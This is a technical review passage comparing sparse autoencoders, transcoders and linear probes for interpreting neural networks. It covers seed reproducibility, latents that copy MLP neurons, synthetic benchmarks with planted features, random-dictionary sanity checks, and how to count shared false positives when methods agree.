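Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, repeated the comparison on FLUX.1[schnell], a model that turns random noise into an image in four steps and processes the prompt and the image in separate streams. They trained SAEs and transcoders with identical architectures to reconstruct the same output, on both streams at three depths. In all six places, transcoders had equal or slightly lower error than SAEs with the same number of active latents.

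Mazur and colleagues also tested an ability that transcoders have and SAEs lack, tracing effects from one latent to another through an MLP. FLUX.1 tends to draw a stop sign red even if the prompt asks for a white one, so they suppressed the latent for red together with three others. When they chose the three by tracing, 82.1% of images had the requested colour, compared with 76.7% when they chose latents that often fire together with the one for red, a rule that also works for SAEs. This difference was not significant, but tracing made the object unrecognisable in fewer images (13.8%, compared with 21.7%).

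None of these scores shows whether transcoders and SAEs contain the same latents. Dunefsky and colleagues left that question to future work, and the two later comparisons report averages over whole dictionaries.

SAEs with similar average scores can learn different latents. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on between 5 million and 500 million tokens. For one BatchTopK design on Gemma 2 2B, the SAE trained on the least data came close to the one trained on the most on reconstruction and sparse probing. But only 2.2% of its latents had a counterpart in the larger run, defined as a latent with encoder and decoder cosine similarities both above 0.7. For the SAE trained on 50 million tokens, 29% of latents had one. In a ReLU design, one loosely matched pair linked a latent for medical topics with one for mathematical expressions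 and code.

Even these figures may be too high. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give, the latents have the same position in both dictionaries. That would be extremely unlikely unless both runs had started from the same random values.

### Latents that copy neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, did examine transcoder latents one by one, but compared them with the MLP's own neurons rather than with SAE latents. (Shabalin also co-wrote the paper by Paulo and colleagues, which recommended transcoders.) In the language models they studied, a neuron multiplies two readings of the MLP's input $x$:

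$$a_i = \sigma(g_i)\,u_i, \qquad g_i = w^{\text{gate}}_i \cdot x, \qquad u_i = w^{\text{up}}_i \cdot x$$

The function $\sigma$ is a smooth version of ReLU, so for large positive $g_i$ it is roughly $g_i$ itself. In that case,

$$a_i \approx g_i u_i = \tfrac{1}{4}\big[(g_i + u_i)^2 - (g_i - u_i)^2\big]$$

Neuron $i$ is strongly positive when the input lies along $w^{\text{gate}}_i + w^{\text{up}}_i$ and strongly negative when it lies along $w^{\text{gate}}_i - w^{\text{up}}_i$. Shabalin and Piotrowski treat each neuron as two units, one for each sign. Each unit has its own encoder direction, and the two units write in opposite directions.

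A transcoder latent counts as a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder directions both have a high cosine similarity with the input and output directions of the same neuron. The threshold is usually 0.7, and 0.6 in some analyses. Chance can't explain such matches. In Gemma 3 4B, an MLP layer has 20,480 neuron directions in 2,560 dimensions, counting both signs of each neuron, and the closest of that many random directions would have a cosine similarity of about 0.09 with a given latent.

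Shabalin and Piotrowski counted neuron features in 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. With a threshold of 0.7, the results for five of them were:

| Transcoder for | Share of dictionary, later layers | Share of active latents, earlier layers | Share of active latents, later layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 7.2% | 22% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 17.7% | 22% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 9.4% | 46% | 55% |
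| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.1% | 24% | 34% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 3.8% | 26% | 14% |
| Median of all 13 | 7.9% | 27% | 51% |

Neuron features (latents that copy neurons) are a small part of most dictionaries, but on average they fire more than ten times as often as other latents. In the second half of a model's layers, they make up about half of the latents active on a token in a typical transcoder. They also make up most of the latents involved in addition in Llama 3.1 8B and in counting characters along a line in Gemma 3 4B.

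The copies also behave like their neurons. A neuron's activation predicts whether its copy fires, with a median AUC of at least 0.977. The accuracy of this prediction depends on the encoder direction as well as the decoder direction. Among pairs with decoder cosines of at least 0.8, the median AUC was about 0.998 when the encoder cosine was above 0.85, but only about 0.61 when it was between 0.3 and 0.5. However, the copies are more selective than the neurons and typically fire about a third as often.

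### Training the same dictionary twice

A latent that reflects something in the network should reappear when someone retrains the dictionary from a different seed. Paulo and Belrose tested this for SAEs in *Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features*. Shabalin and Piotrowski report that most of the latents in that test differed between the SAEs.

Shabalin and Piotrowski ran the same test on pairs of TopK transcoders for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their seed. They counted a latent as reproduced if its encoder and decoder vectors both had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with those of a single latent in the other transcoder.

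| Dictionary size | Reproduced latents | Share of these that are neuron features | Neuron features reproduced | Other latents reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 9,800 | 78% | 94% | 9% |
| 262,144 | 20,400 | 62% | 89% | 3% |
| 1,048,576 | 22,000 | 48% | 91% | 1% |

Around nine in ten neuron features were reproduced at every dictionary size, but hardly any of the other latents were. Making the dictionary 32 times as large only about doubled the number of reproduced latents.

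Part of the reason is that training barely changed many latents. In the transcoder with 262,144 latents, the encoder directions of neuron features typically no longer resembled their random starting directions at all. For the other latents, the median cosine with the starting direction was 0.48, compared with about 0.02 for unrelated directions.

This leftover randomness lowers the match rate even when two runs learn the same thing. Suppose both runs learn the same direction for a latent, but each keeps a cosine of $c$ with its own random start. If the two starts are at right angles to each other and to the learned direction, the cosine between the final directions is

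$$1 - c^2$$

For $c = 0.48$, this is 0.77, which just passes the test. For any $c$ above 0.55, it is below 0.7, so the pair fails even though the learned parts are identical. The cosines with the start were spread almost evenly over the range, so close to half of these latents could fail for this reason alone. The low match rate therefore partly reflects incomplete training, not only differences in what the dictionaries learned about the network.

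The training method also matters. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained JumpReLU transcoders of the same size, most of the non-neuron latents that still fired had moved far from where they started. About 67,000 latents were reproduced, and at most 13,000 of them were neuron features. The others make up at least 80% of the reproduced latents, and Shabalin and Piotrowski do not know what they are.

When the encoder directions started at the neurons' directions, with a little noise, the share of latents whose encoder direction had a cosine above 0.5 with some neuron rose from 11% to 92%, and training reached the same loss sooner. The loss evidently has little effect on which of several very different dictionaries training produces. If two research groups both used this starting point, they would get similar latents largely because of it.

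Some results for SAEs are more encouraging. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) cite overlaps as low as 30% between standard SAEs trained from different seeds, but argue that SAEs can be trained to learn much more consistent features. They paired the latents of two TopK SAEs one to one to match their decoder directions as closely as possible. On language-model activations, the average cosine between paired directions, ignoring sign, was about 0.80.

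Many latents could be unmatched despite this average. If 60% of the pairs were identical and 40% had a cosine similarity of 0.5, the average would be 0.80, but the latter 40% would fail a threshold of 0.7. The measure also ignores encoder directions. It seems to track meaning, though, since dictionaries with higher averages also had latents with more similar descriptions.

Song and colleagues also use a theorem on when sparse dictionaries are unique. It says that two dictionaries that reconstruct a suitable set of examples perfectly, with at most $k$ active latents each, must be the same apart from order and scale. A set of

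$$k\binom{m}{k}^2$$

examples is enough for $m$ latents. For 32,768 latents with 32 active, that number has about 220 digits. Far fewer examples may be enough in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee that two real SAEs will agree.

Later work offers a middle position. Ghosh and colleagues report that Lan and colleagues found that the spaces spanned by SAE latents are similar even across different language models. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents contribute little to reconstruction or prediction, and that they cluster in small subspaces that recur. Different runs may learn different directions that span the same subspace, so comparing groups of latents helps here, as it does with the curves that Bhalla and colleagues studied.

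A method that doesn't reproduce its own results provides weak evidence about another method's. In the earlier example, an SAE has a matching latent for half of a probe's correct concepts and a tenth of its mistakes, so a match multiplies the odds that the probe is right by five. A missing latent multiplies them by 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, so it is a poor reason to reject the probe. If matches are independent across runs, a researcher who trains five SAEs and reports a success when any of them has a match will do so for 97% of the correct concepts and 41% of the mistakes, which lowers the likelihood ratio from 5 to 2.4. It is fairer to report how many runs had a match.

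### Latents and the MLP's own computation

A latent that fails to return might still describe the MLP correctly. To test this, Shabalin and Piotrowski used the Jacobian, a matrix that gives the change in each output entry for a small change in each input entry. A transcoder's Jacobian is

$$J_{\text{TC}}(x) = \sum_{j \text{ active}} d_j\, e_j^{\top}$$

where $e_j$ and $d_j$ are the encoder and decoder directions of latent $j$. Jacobian alignment is the cosine between this matrix and the MLP's Jacobian, treating each as one long vector.

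A transcoder can predict the output perfectly and still fail this test. In Guo and colleagues' example, two entries are always equal, and a latent that reads the unused one would have an alignment of 0 with the MLP.

At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, a public transcoder had an alignment of about 0.3. Its neuron features alone also gave about 0.3, while its other latents together gave about 0.05. In the later layers of the Gemma 3 models, keeping only the strongest neurons, in the same number as the transcoder's active latents, gave an alignment 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoder's.

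The MLP's Jacobian is a sum with one term for each neuron, so this test favors latents that copy neurons, but other latents can also score well. If two equally important neurons have directions at right angles, a latent that adds them would have an alignment of 0.71 with their joint contribution. The non-neuron latents scored much lower. But the Jacobian describes only the effects of small changes, and Shabalin and Piotrowski did not test whether larger interventions on these latents have the right effects.

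A further test supports the same conclusion. It replaced each MLP with its most active neurons, followed by a trained linear map, and compared the result with transcoders. The neurons had a larger squared error than the transcoders but kept the model's predictions closer to the original. Some of what a transcoder reconstructs therefore makes little difference to the model's predictions.

### Concepts that no single neuron represents

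Transcoders contain some concepts that neurons lack, but sparse probing is a poor way to find them. Shabalin and Piotrowski ran Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 tasks on eight models, using one neuron or one transcoder latent per task. Neurons had a higher average AUC in every model, by 0.01 to 0.07. Transcoders consistently did better only at detecting particular pairs of words.

So Shabalin and Piotrowski built 1,500 more tests of this kind, for pairs such as "social security" and "prime factors". The negative examples contained one of the two words without the other. After choosing the best single neuron or latent for each pair, they also found the web text that activated it most strongly and checked whether the pair was there. The results for Gemma 3 4B, with AUCs averaged over the pairs at each of the first six layers, were:

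| | AUC with one unit | AUC with eight units | Strongest text contains the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.854–0.891 | 0.982–0.991 | 0.0% |
| Transcoder latents | 0.964–0.988 | 0.988–0.996 | 75.6% |

Shabalin and Piotrowski report an average AUC of 0.988 for neurons, which is consistent with their results for eight neurons but not for one. A classifier using eight neurons detects "social security" almost perfectly, but the best single neuron for a word pair practically never responds most strongly to that pair.

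A transcoder does not always have a latent for the pair either. In Qwen 3 4B, the text that activated a latent most strongly contained the pair for 21.7% of the latents from a Matryoshka transcoder and 2.6% of those from an ordinary TopK transcoder, although the two transcoders had about the same AUC.

One of their case studies shows how a latent can improve on individual neurons. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons at layer 22 are active. One responds to "red" but also to "transparent", another responds to colour words, and the third responds to similar-sounding words such as "ted". A TopK transcoder had two latents that combined neurons like these, and their strongest activations were all on "red". The decoder direction of one of these latents had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with a weighted sum of four neurons, compared with 0.73 with the closest single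 neuron. In a public transcoder for the same layer, the only latents involved in the translation were copies of the three neurons, and the copy of the first still responded to both "red" and "transparent".

### When both dictionaries copy the same neuron

SAEs also copy neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two SAEs from different seeds on the outputs of the same MLP layer. They counted a latent as a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the output direction of the same neuron. About 4.4% of the latents qualified, and they made up 19% of the active ones. The other SAE also contained 83% of these neuron features, compared with 1.2% of the remaining latents.

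An SAE and a transcoder for this layer therefore probably contain copies of many of the same neurons. If each copy's decoder direction has a cosine of 0.9 with the neuron's, and the two deviate from it in unrelated ways, the cosine between them will be 0.81, which most researchers would call a match. Shabalin and Piotrowski did not pair their SAE latents with their transcoder latents, so we still don't know how much of the agreement comes from such copies. They also did not study SAEs on the residual stream, which many of the comparisons with probes use.

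If an SAE and a transcoder both copy the same neuron, that neuron is a common cause of their agreement. Unlike accented letters in a badly chosen set of sentences, it is a real part of the network, so the agreement is good evidence that the latents correspond to something the MLP uses. It is much weaker evidence that their label is correct. If both dictionaries copied the neuron for "red" and "transparent", a researcher who tested them only on sentences about colours would name both latents "red". Comparing the two would not reveal the mistake, because both would contain the same mixture.

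Matches between latents that are not copies of MLP neurons would be more informative, at least for TopK dictionaries, where such latents rarely match even across two runs of the same method. Researchers can tell copies from other latents with little compute, because comparing a latent with every MLP neuron requires only the weights.

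## Tests with known answers and with random dictionaries

Comparing a latent with the MLP's neurons can show where the latent came from, but not whether its label is right. To find out whether two methods tend to make the same mistakes, researchers need cases where they already know the answer. The definition of independent confirmation compares $P(B \mid A, \neg H)$ with $P(B \mid \neg H)$. Both probabilities concern cases where the hypothesis is false, and nobody knows which cases those are in a real network.

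Counting how often two methods agree doesn't show whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose a researcher tries a probe and an SAE on 100 candidate concepts. Both methods give a positive result for 50 of them, only the probe for 10, only the SAE for 10, and neither for 30. If the network represents the 50 shared positives and none of the other candidates, the methods never gave a false positive for the same concept. But the counts would be the same if 20 of the shared positives were false. The network would then lack 70 of the candidates, and the SAE would give a positive result for 43% of those, but for 67% of the ones where the probe gave a false positive.

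To tell these two situations apart, researchers can build the data or the network themselves, so that they know what is in it.

### Sixteen thousand planted features

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates artificial activations from 16,384 features, each of which is a direction in a 768-dimensional space. An activation is a weighted sum of the directions of the features present, about 34 at once, plus a constant. The directions overlap a little, and a typical feature has a cosine of about 0.15 with its nearest neighbour.

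To make the data more like language, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made some features occur together more often than chance and arranged most features in hierarchies. For example, "golden retriever" can be present only if "dog" is, and features with the same parent, such as "dog" and "bird", can't be present together. They constructed the data so that the linear representation hypothesis is true of it.

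Linear probes for the 4,096 most frequent features had an average F1 of 0.974. The best SAEs, which used the Matryoshka design and had 4,096 latents, reached about 0.88. The comparison disadvantages the SAEs because each probe had a threshold tuned for F1, while a latent counted as firing whenever its activation was above zero. But it also favors them, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso scored each latent on whichever feature its decoder direction matched best, so features that no latent matched do not lower the average. There were 16,384 features, so at least 12,288 went unmatched.

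Probes and SAEs also go wrong for different reasons here. A probe is trained on the correct labels, so its only difficulty is interference from other features. An SAE with too few latents can reduce its reconstruction error by mixing features that tend to occur together. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso strengthened the correlations between features, most SAEs explained more of the variance, but their F1 fell slightly. Training a probe doesn't reward this mixing, so the two methods probably don't share this kind of error.

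The most extreme case was the Matching Pursuit SAE, which chooses its latents one at a time, each to best fit what the earlier ones left unexplained. It had the best reconstruction of the five designs but poor F1. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, it explained even more of the variance but matched the true features less well. They conclude that it was exploiting chance overlaps between directions.

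Every probe in this test targeted a feature that exists, so the scores measure how often each method detects a real feature but not its false positive rate.

### A language model with known units

Artificial activations have no text behind them. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, instead trained a small language model whose internal units are easy to identify. It has five layers and learned from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active ones contribute on any token. The MLP's output is therefore exactly

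$$y = \sum_{i \in S} a_i\, v_i$$

where $S$ contains the eight active neurons, $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $v_i$ is the direction it writes in a space of 256 dimensions.

These neurons are also much easier to interpret than those in an ordinary model. GPT-4o-mini described 100 of them from example texts, then used the descriptions to predict whether each neuron was active on new texts. It was right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons from an ordinary model that predicts text equally well. One neuron responds to loud noises, for example, and another to the moral at the end of a story.

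Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE and a transcoder on the middle layer. Both had the correct number of latents (8,192) and the correct number active at a time (eight). For each neuron, they found the latent whose direction was closest to $v_i$. The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder's output directions and 0.465 for the SAE's decoder directions.

The closest of 8,192 random directions in 256 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.24 with a given direction. Both dictionaries are well above that, although the real chance level is probably higher because the MLP's outputs vary more along some directions than others. At a cosine of 0.709, half of a latent's squared length lies along the neuron's direction, and at 0.465 only about a fifth does. The averages also don't show whether most latents are mediocre matches or a few are excellent and the rest poor.

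The SAE's result is surprising because its assumptions were all true. Every output was a sum of eight vectors from a fixed list of 8,192, so a perfect SAE was possible. The transcoder did better even though its task was harder, since it had to predict the output without seeing it. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the harder task helped, because an SAE can reconstruct outputs with convenient directions that the network doesn't use, while a transcoder must also learn which inputs produce which outputs.

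Korznikov and colleagues tested whether the transcoder did better because it has the same form as this unusual MLP. They changed the number of active latents and tried two other sparsity rules, so that the forms no longer matched. The transcoder still did better every time, with average cosines between 0.56 and 0.72, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 for the SAE.

Another reason for caution is that a latent that copies a neuron is correct by definition in this model. Shabalin and Piotrowski showed that transcoders for ordinary models also copy neurons, but neurons in those models can respond to several unrelated things. Korznikov and colleagues modeled this situation by training a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse one. Each dense neuron drew 80% of its activity from about 150 of the original neurons. A transcoder trained on the dense MLP would be a harder test, because the correct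 latents would still be the original 8,192 neurons, and a copy of a dense neuron would be a mixture of them.

### New combinations of familiar concepts

SynthSAEBench tested its probes on the same kinds of combinations they were trained on. As described earlier, both probes and SAEs did badly when Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested them on combinations missing from training.

Part of their explanation comes from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a sparse signal from fewer measurements than it has entries. Let $m$ be the number of concepts and $k$ the number active at once. Leaving out constant factors, a good nonlinear method needs about

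$$k \ln\frac{m}{k}$$

dimensions, while linear recovery needs about

$$\frac{k^2}{\ln k}\,\ln\frac{m}{k}$$

In the earlier example of a million concepts with 100 active, $\ln(m/k)$ is 9.21. The nonlinear method needs about 920 dimensions ($100 \times 9.21$), and linear recovery needs about 20,000 ($10{,}000 / 4.61 \times 9.21$). In simulations with 50 to 200 concepts, Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that the constant omitted from the first formula was about 2. With that constant, the nonlinear method would need about 1,840 dimensions, still less than half the width of a typical language model.

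The nonlinear method needs fewer dimensions because it can identify which concepts are active and correct for their interference, whereas a linear readout has to use the same weights regardless of which other concepts are active.

The earlier example of French, news and sport, squeezed into two dimensions, shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the directions are 120° apart:

| Concept | Direction |
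|---|---|
| French | (2, 0) |
| News | (−0.5, 0.87) |
| Sport | (−0.5, −0.87) |

Each concept that is present has a strength between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and the probe has to tell whether the strength of French is above 0.5. The training texts combine French with news, or news with sport. The readout $x + 0.58y$ ignores news completely:

$$x + 0.58y = 2 f_{\text{French}} - f_{\text{sport}}$$

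French and sport never occur together in training, so a threshold of 1 classifies every training text correctly. But in French texts about sport, sport lowers the score, which exceeds 1 only if $f_{\text{French}}$ is above $0.5 + f_{\text{sport}}/2$. Accuracy therefore falls from 100% to 75%, and every error is a missed French text.

An SAE with a larger encoder recovered the concepts almost perfectly on pairs it had seen, but it treated every activation from the new pair as if it came from one of those pairs. It had therefore learned the same kind of shortcut as the probe.

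A larger experiment used 100 concepts in 47 dimensions, with 10 active at once. Probes were 68% accurate on new combinations, where guessing would give 50%. A dictionary learned by a classical method reached 88%, and every type of SAE did worse than the probes.

The SAEs did worse with more concepts. With 5,000 concepts, a ReLU SAE activated about 120 latents on an input with 10 active concepts, and fewer than 1% of those latents were correct. A TopK SAE activated about the right number, but only 3% were correct. With 100 concepts, the TopK decoder directions were good, with an average cosine of 0.93. The paper's text contradicts one of its captions on whether they stayed good with more concepts.

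### Why the probes did well in one test and badly in the other

The number of dimensions doesn't explain the difference. SynthSAEBench has 768 dimensions, which should also be too few for linear recovery, since the linear formula gives about 2,000 and the other formula about 210. But the linear formula gives the number needed to read the concepts accurately in every possible combination, while an average F1 mostly reflects typical combinations.

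Interference explains more of it. If a probe simply projects the activation onto a concept's direction, the other active concepts add an error of typical size

$$s\,\sqrt{\frac{k-1}{d}}$$

where $s$ is the typical strength of a concept and $d$ is the number of dimensions. A trained probe can do better by tilting away from common sources of interference, but the formula gives a rough idea of the difficulty.

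| | SynthSAEBench | 100 concepts in 47 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Question for the probe | Is the feature present? | Is its strength above 0.5? |
| Typical distance from the cut-off | about 2.2 | 0.25 |
| Typical interference | about 0.9 | about 0.25 |
| Combinations in the test | like those in training | absent from training |

On SynthSAEBench, a feature that is present has a strength of about 4 to 5, so interference seldom moves it across a cut-off set at half that strength. In the other test, typical interference is as large as the typical distance from the cut-off.

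The new combinations probably matter even more, because most methods were accurate on familiar ones. In training, the target concept appeared only with concepts from the first half of the list, while inputs without the target could contain concepts from either half. A concept from the second half was therefore evidence that the target was absent. In the test, the target was always present and appeared only with concepts from the second half, so a probe that had learned this pattern would underestimate the target every time.

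Probing a real model could resemble either test. Testing a French probe on ordinary French texts is more like the first. A dishonesty probe that has to work in unfamiliar situations is more like the second, and a matching SAE latent would be less reassuring in that case.

### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina had earlier worked on *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, which combines another test on planted features with a test on real models. The planted-feature test used 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average and some about 20,000 times as frequent as others. All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7–9%.

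Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent. This makes sense, because a feature that is present 20,000 times as often contributes about 20,000 times as much to the reconstruction error. An SAE may therefore lack a latent for a rare concept that a probe has correctly identified.

When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but BatchTopK still found only 3 of the 3,200 with a cosine above 0.8.

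The two groups also got conflicting results for Matryoshka SAEs, which matched the true features best in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments but came last when Korznikov and colleagues ran their own four SAEs on SynthSAEBench. TopK, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso hadn't tried, came first in that run. Training details evidently matter a lot, so neither test shows how well a given design recovers features in general.

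For real models, Korznikov and colleagues asked whether the usual scores could distinguish a trained SAE from one with random parts. They used three kinds of partly random SAE:

- With a frozen decoder, the directions that latents write are random and never change, while the encoder learns as usual.
- With a frozen encoder, the directions that latents detect are random, while the thresholds and the decoder learn.
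- With a soft-frozen decoder, each decoder direction can move, but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start.

The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents and about 160 active at a time.

| | Variance explained | Interpretability | Sparse probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
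| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | – | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | – | 0.64 | 0.64 |

GPT-4o-mini scored interpretability much as it did for the Sparse Transformer's neurons. Causal editing replaces the values of some latents for "Paris" with their values for "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still say that people in Paris speak French.

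Korznikov and colleagues compare the trained SAE with whichever partly random SAE scores best on each measure. The trained SAE scores 0.90 against 0.87 for interpretability, 0.72 against 0.69 for sparse probing, and 0.72 against 0.73 for causal editing. The differences are small, but no single partly random SAE comes this close on all three measures. The soft-frozen SAE scores lower than the trained one on probing, and the frozen-decoder SAE scores much lower on editing.

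The soft-frozen decoder is also only partly random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its random start can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a real feature at right angles to that start, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. The best match expected by chance in this space would have a cosine of about 0.10. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that such a latent has practically no chance of reaching an arbitrary feature exactly, but it can move much of the way towards one. When they raised the minimum cosine to 0.95, which limits the cosine with a feature at right angles to the start to 0.31, the scores fell only a little further, to 0.64 for probing and 0.68 for editing.

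Some of the measures are poor at distinguishing dictionaries. The editing score is the average of two scores, one for changing the intended fact and one for leaving other facts unchanged. An edit that does nothing gets 0 on the first and 1 on the second, so it should score about 0.5 overall. On Llama 3 8B, a frozen dictionary that explained none of the variance and had a probing score of exactly 0.5 still scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. Equal editing scores on that model are therefore poor evidence that two dictionaries are equally good.

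Sparse probing has a different weakness. With 73,728 latents to choose from, some will separate the labelled examples even if their directions are random. If a researcher would have found an equally good latent in a frozen dictionary, finding one in the trained SAE that agrees with a probe adds nothing to what the probe has already shown.

### Whether a particular latent is arbitrary

Similar average scores for trained and random dictionaries do not show that every trained latent is arbitrary. Korznikov and colleagues report averages of 0.72 for trained dictionaries and 0.69 for random ones. Suppose the best latent in a random dictionary scores 0.69 on every task. A trained dictionary could average 0.72 by scoring 0.69 on nine tasks out of ten and 0.99 on the tenth. A researcher whose French latent scored 0.99 on the tenth task would have good reason to trust it.

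The trained SAEs did better more often than one would expect from the headline figures. Korznikov and colleagues made 30 comparisons on each measure, across three layers in two models. The trained SAE did significantly better in all 30 for explained variance, in 21 for sparse probing and in 20 for causal editing. In the table's setting, its lead grew when five latents were used per task instead of one, with a score of 0.85 against 0.80.

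Training the encoder, which determines the inputs a latent responds to, also seems to matter for interpretability. Only about 30% of latents with random encoder directions scored above 0.7. The other two variants trained the encoder, so even a latent with a random decoder direction could respond to something meaningful.

Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing how SAEs are currently evaluated, not rejecting SAEs themselves. They recommend training the frozen versions alongside any new design and comparing them on each measure separately. A claim about one latent could be checked in a similar way, by using the same labels to find the best latent in a frozen dictionary and testing whether it does as well as the original on new examples.

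### Networks that have learned nothing

Researchers can also randomise the network instead of the dictionary. In 2025, Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on transformers with random weights. These SAEs' latents got automated interpretability scores similar to those of latents from trained transformers. An SAE can find latents for particular words even in an untrained network, and a language model can easily describe them. Such latents reflect real patterns in the activations, but they don't show that the network learned anything.

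*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, from the same year, argues that probes, SAEs and even causal methods can produce plausible explanations of untrained networks. Its title refers to a similar result in neuroscience, where researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. A standard analysis that did not correct for the huge number of comparisons found apparent brain activity. The paper recommends treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against explicit alternatives.

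An untrained copy of a model is a useful alternative because we know in advance that training did not give it a representation of French. If a probe and an SAE latent both find "French" in the copy's activations on real text, both results would wrongly support the claim that it did. This can easily happen with a probe, as the argument about random functions showed, and it can also happen with an SAE if the concept depends on a few common words.

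### Counting errors that coincide

None of these studies reports how often one method is wrong where another is also wrong, and none of the tests with known units includes all three methods.

| Test | Known units | Probes | SAEs | Transcoders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 16,384 directions | yes | yes | no |
| Barin-Pacela and colleagues | 50 to 10,000 directions | yes | yes | no |
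| Korznikov and colleagues, *Sparse Transformer* | 8,192 neurons per layer | no | yes | yes |
| Korznikov and colleagues, *Sanity Checks* | 3,200 directions | no | yes | no |

The overlap would not be difficult to measure on SynthSAEBench, because the researcher knows exactly when each feature is present and can count the cases that both methods miss. The probes missed 3.2% of cases on average. Suppose the matching latent misses 12%. If the misses are unrelated, both methods will miss about 0.4% of cases, but if the latent misses everything the probe misses, both will miss 3.2%. For a feature present in 10,000 samples, those rates give about 38 and 320 shared misses.

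False alarms should be counted separately from misses, because both methods may err much more often when a feature is present than when it is absent. Pooling all the samples would then make their errors look related even if they were not. Some errors will also coincide because both methods read the same activation and do worse when a feature is weak or interference is strong. Comparing cases with similar feature strength and interference would show whether anything else causes the methods to fail together.

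Directions allow a similar check. Let $c_T$ and $c_S$ be the cosines of a transcoder direction and an SAE direction with the true one, and let $r$ be the cosine between the parts of the two directions that deviate from it. The cosine between the two learned directions is then

$$c_T\, c_S + r\,\sqrt{(1-c_T^2)(1-c_S^2)}$$

For a neuron in the Sparse Transformer with the average cosines, 0.709 and 0.465, the cosine between the two learned directions is $0.33 + 0.62\,r$. If the two methods' errors are unrelated, $r$ is 0 and the cosine is only 0.33, not far above the chance level of 0.24. A measured cosine of 0.64 would mean that $r$ is 0.5, so the much better agreement would come from the methods making similar errors.

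To measure shared false positives, the researcher also needs concepts that have no direction of their own. In artificial data, one such concept could be a label like "French" that makes several planted features more common, including one for accents. A probe trained on this label might score well by detecting accents, and a search of the SAE's dictionary might find the accent latent.

Suppose the researcher creates 1,000 such decoys and decides in advance what counts as a positive result. If each method gives a false positive for 300 of them and the errors are independent, the methods would share about 90 false positives. In the earlier worked example, two positive results had a likelihood ratio of 9 at that shared rate. The ratio would fall to about 3.9 with 210 shared false positives, and to 3 with 300 if the methods' misses also coincided.

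The Sparse Transformer would be good for comparing all three methods, because its models are public and anyone can see which neurons are active on each token. A researcher could train a probe for each neuron, pair it with the closest SAE and transcoder latents, and count the errors on new stories. Applying the methods to an untrained copy of a larger model could provide examples of false positives on ordinary text.

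The answer would depend on the decoys. If every decoy comes with a strong cue such as accents, the probe and the SAE will probably often fail together. If the decoys depend on dozens of weak cues, the probe may fail much more often than a single latent. Each kind of error would therefore have to be counted separately.

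## Which rival explanations agreement can rule out

Nobody has yet counted how often probes, SAEs and transcoders share false positives, so a researcher can't look up how much evidence a particular agreement provides. But they can name a rival explanation, such as accented letters, and work out whether the second method would have disagreed if that explanation were true.

### Eliminating rivals one at a time

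*Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (Schupbach, 2018) builds a general account of agreement on this idea. Its main example is Brownian motion. In 1827, the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water. He suspected that the motion was peculiar to the plant they came from, *Clarkia pulchella*, but the pollen of other plants moved too. He then tried powdered minerals, which also moved, so the cause could not be a vital force in living matter. Later experimenters varied the liquid, the container and the lighting. When the physicist Jean Perrin reviewed their work in the early twentieth century, he concluded that the motion had to come from within the liquid, as Einstein's molecular theory implied.

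These experiments were far from independent. Two experiments with different pollens used the same water, vessel and lighting, so a fault in any of these would have affected both. The second pollen was worth trying because it should have stayed still if only *Clarkia* pollen moved. Schupbach therefore counts a new method as usefully different if the same result is very likely under the favoured hypothesis but very unlikely under some rival that hasn't yet been ruled out. The new method can resemble the old ones in every other way.

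This fits with the earlier definition of independence if we split the falsity of $H$ into separate rivals, $r$:

$$P(B \mid A, \neg H) = \sum_r P(r \mid A, \neg H)\; P(B \mid A, r)$$

In the earlier numerical example, two-thirds of the first method's false positives come from the shared artifact and one-third from errors of its own. The second method also gives a false positive whenever the artifact is present, but does so in only 12.5% of other cases. Its agreement is therefore good evidence that the first method hasn't made an error of its own, but no evidence against the artifact.

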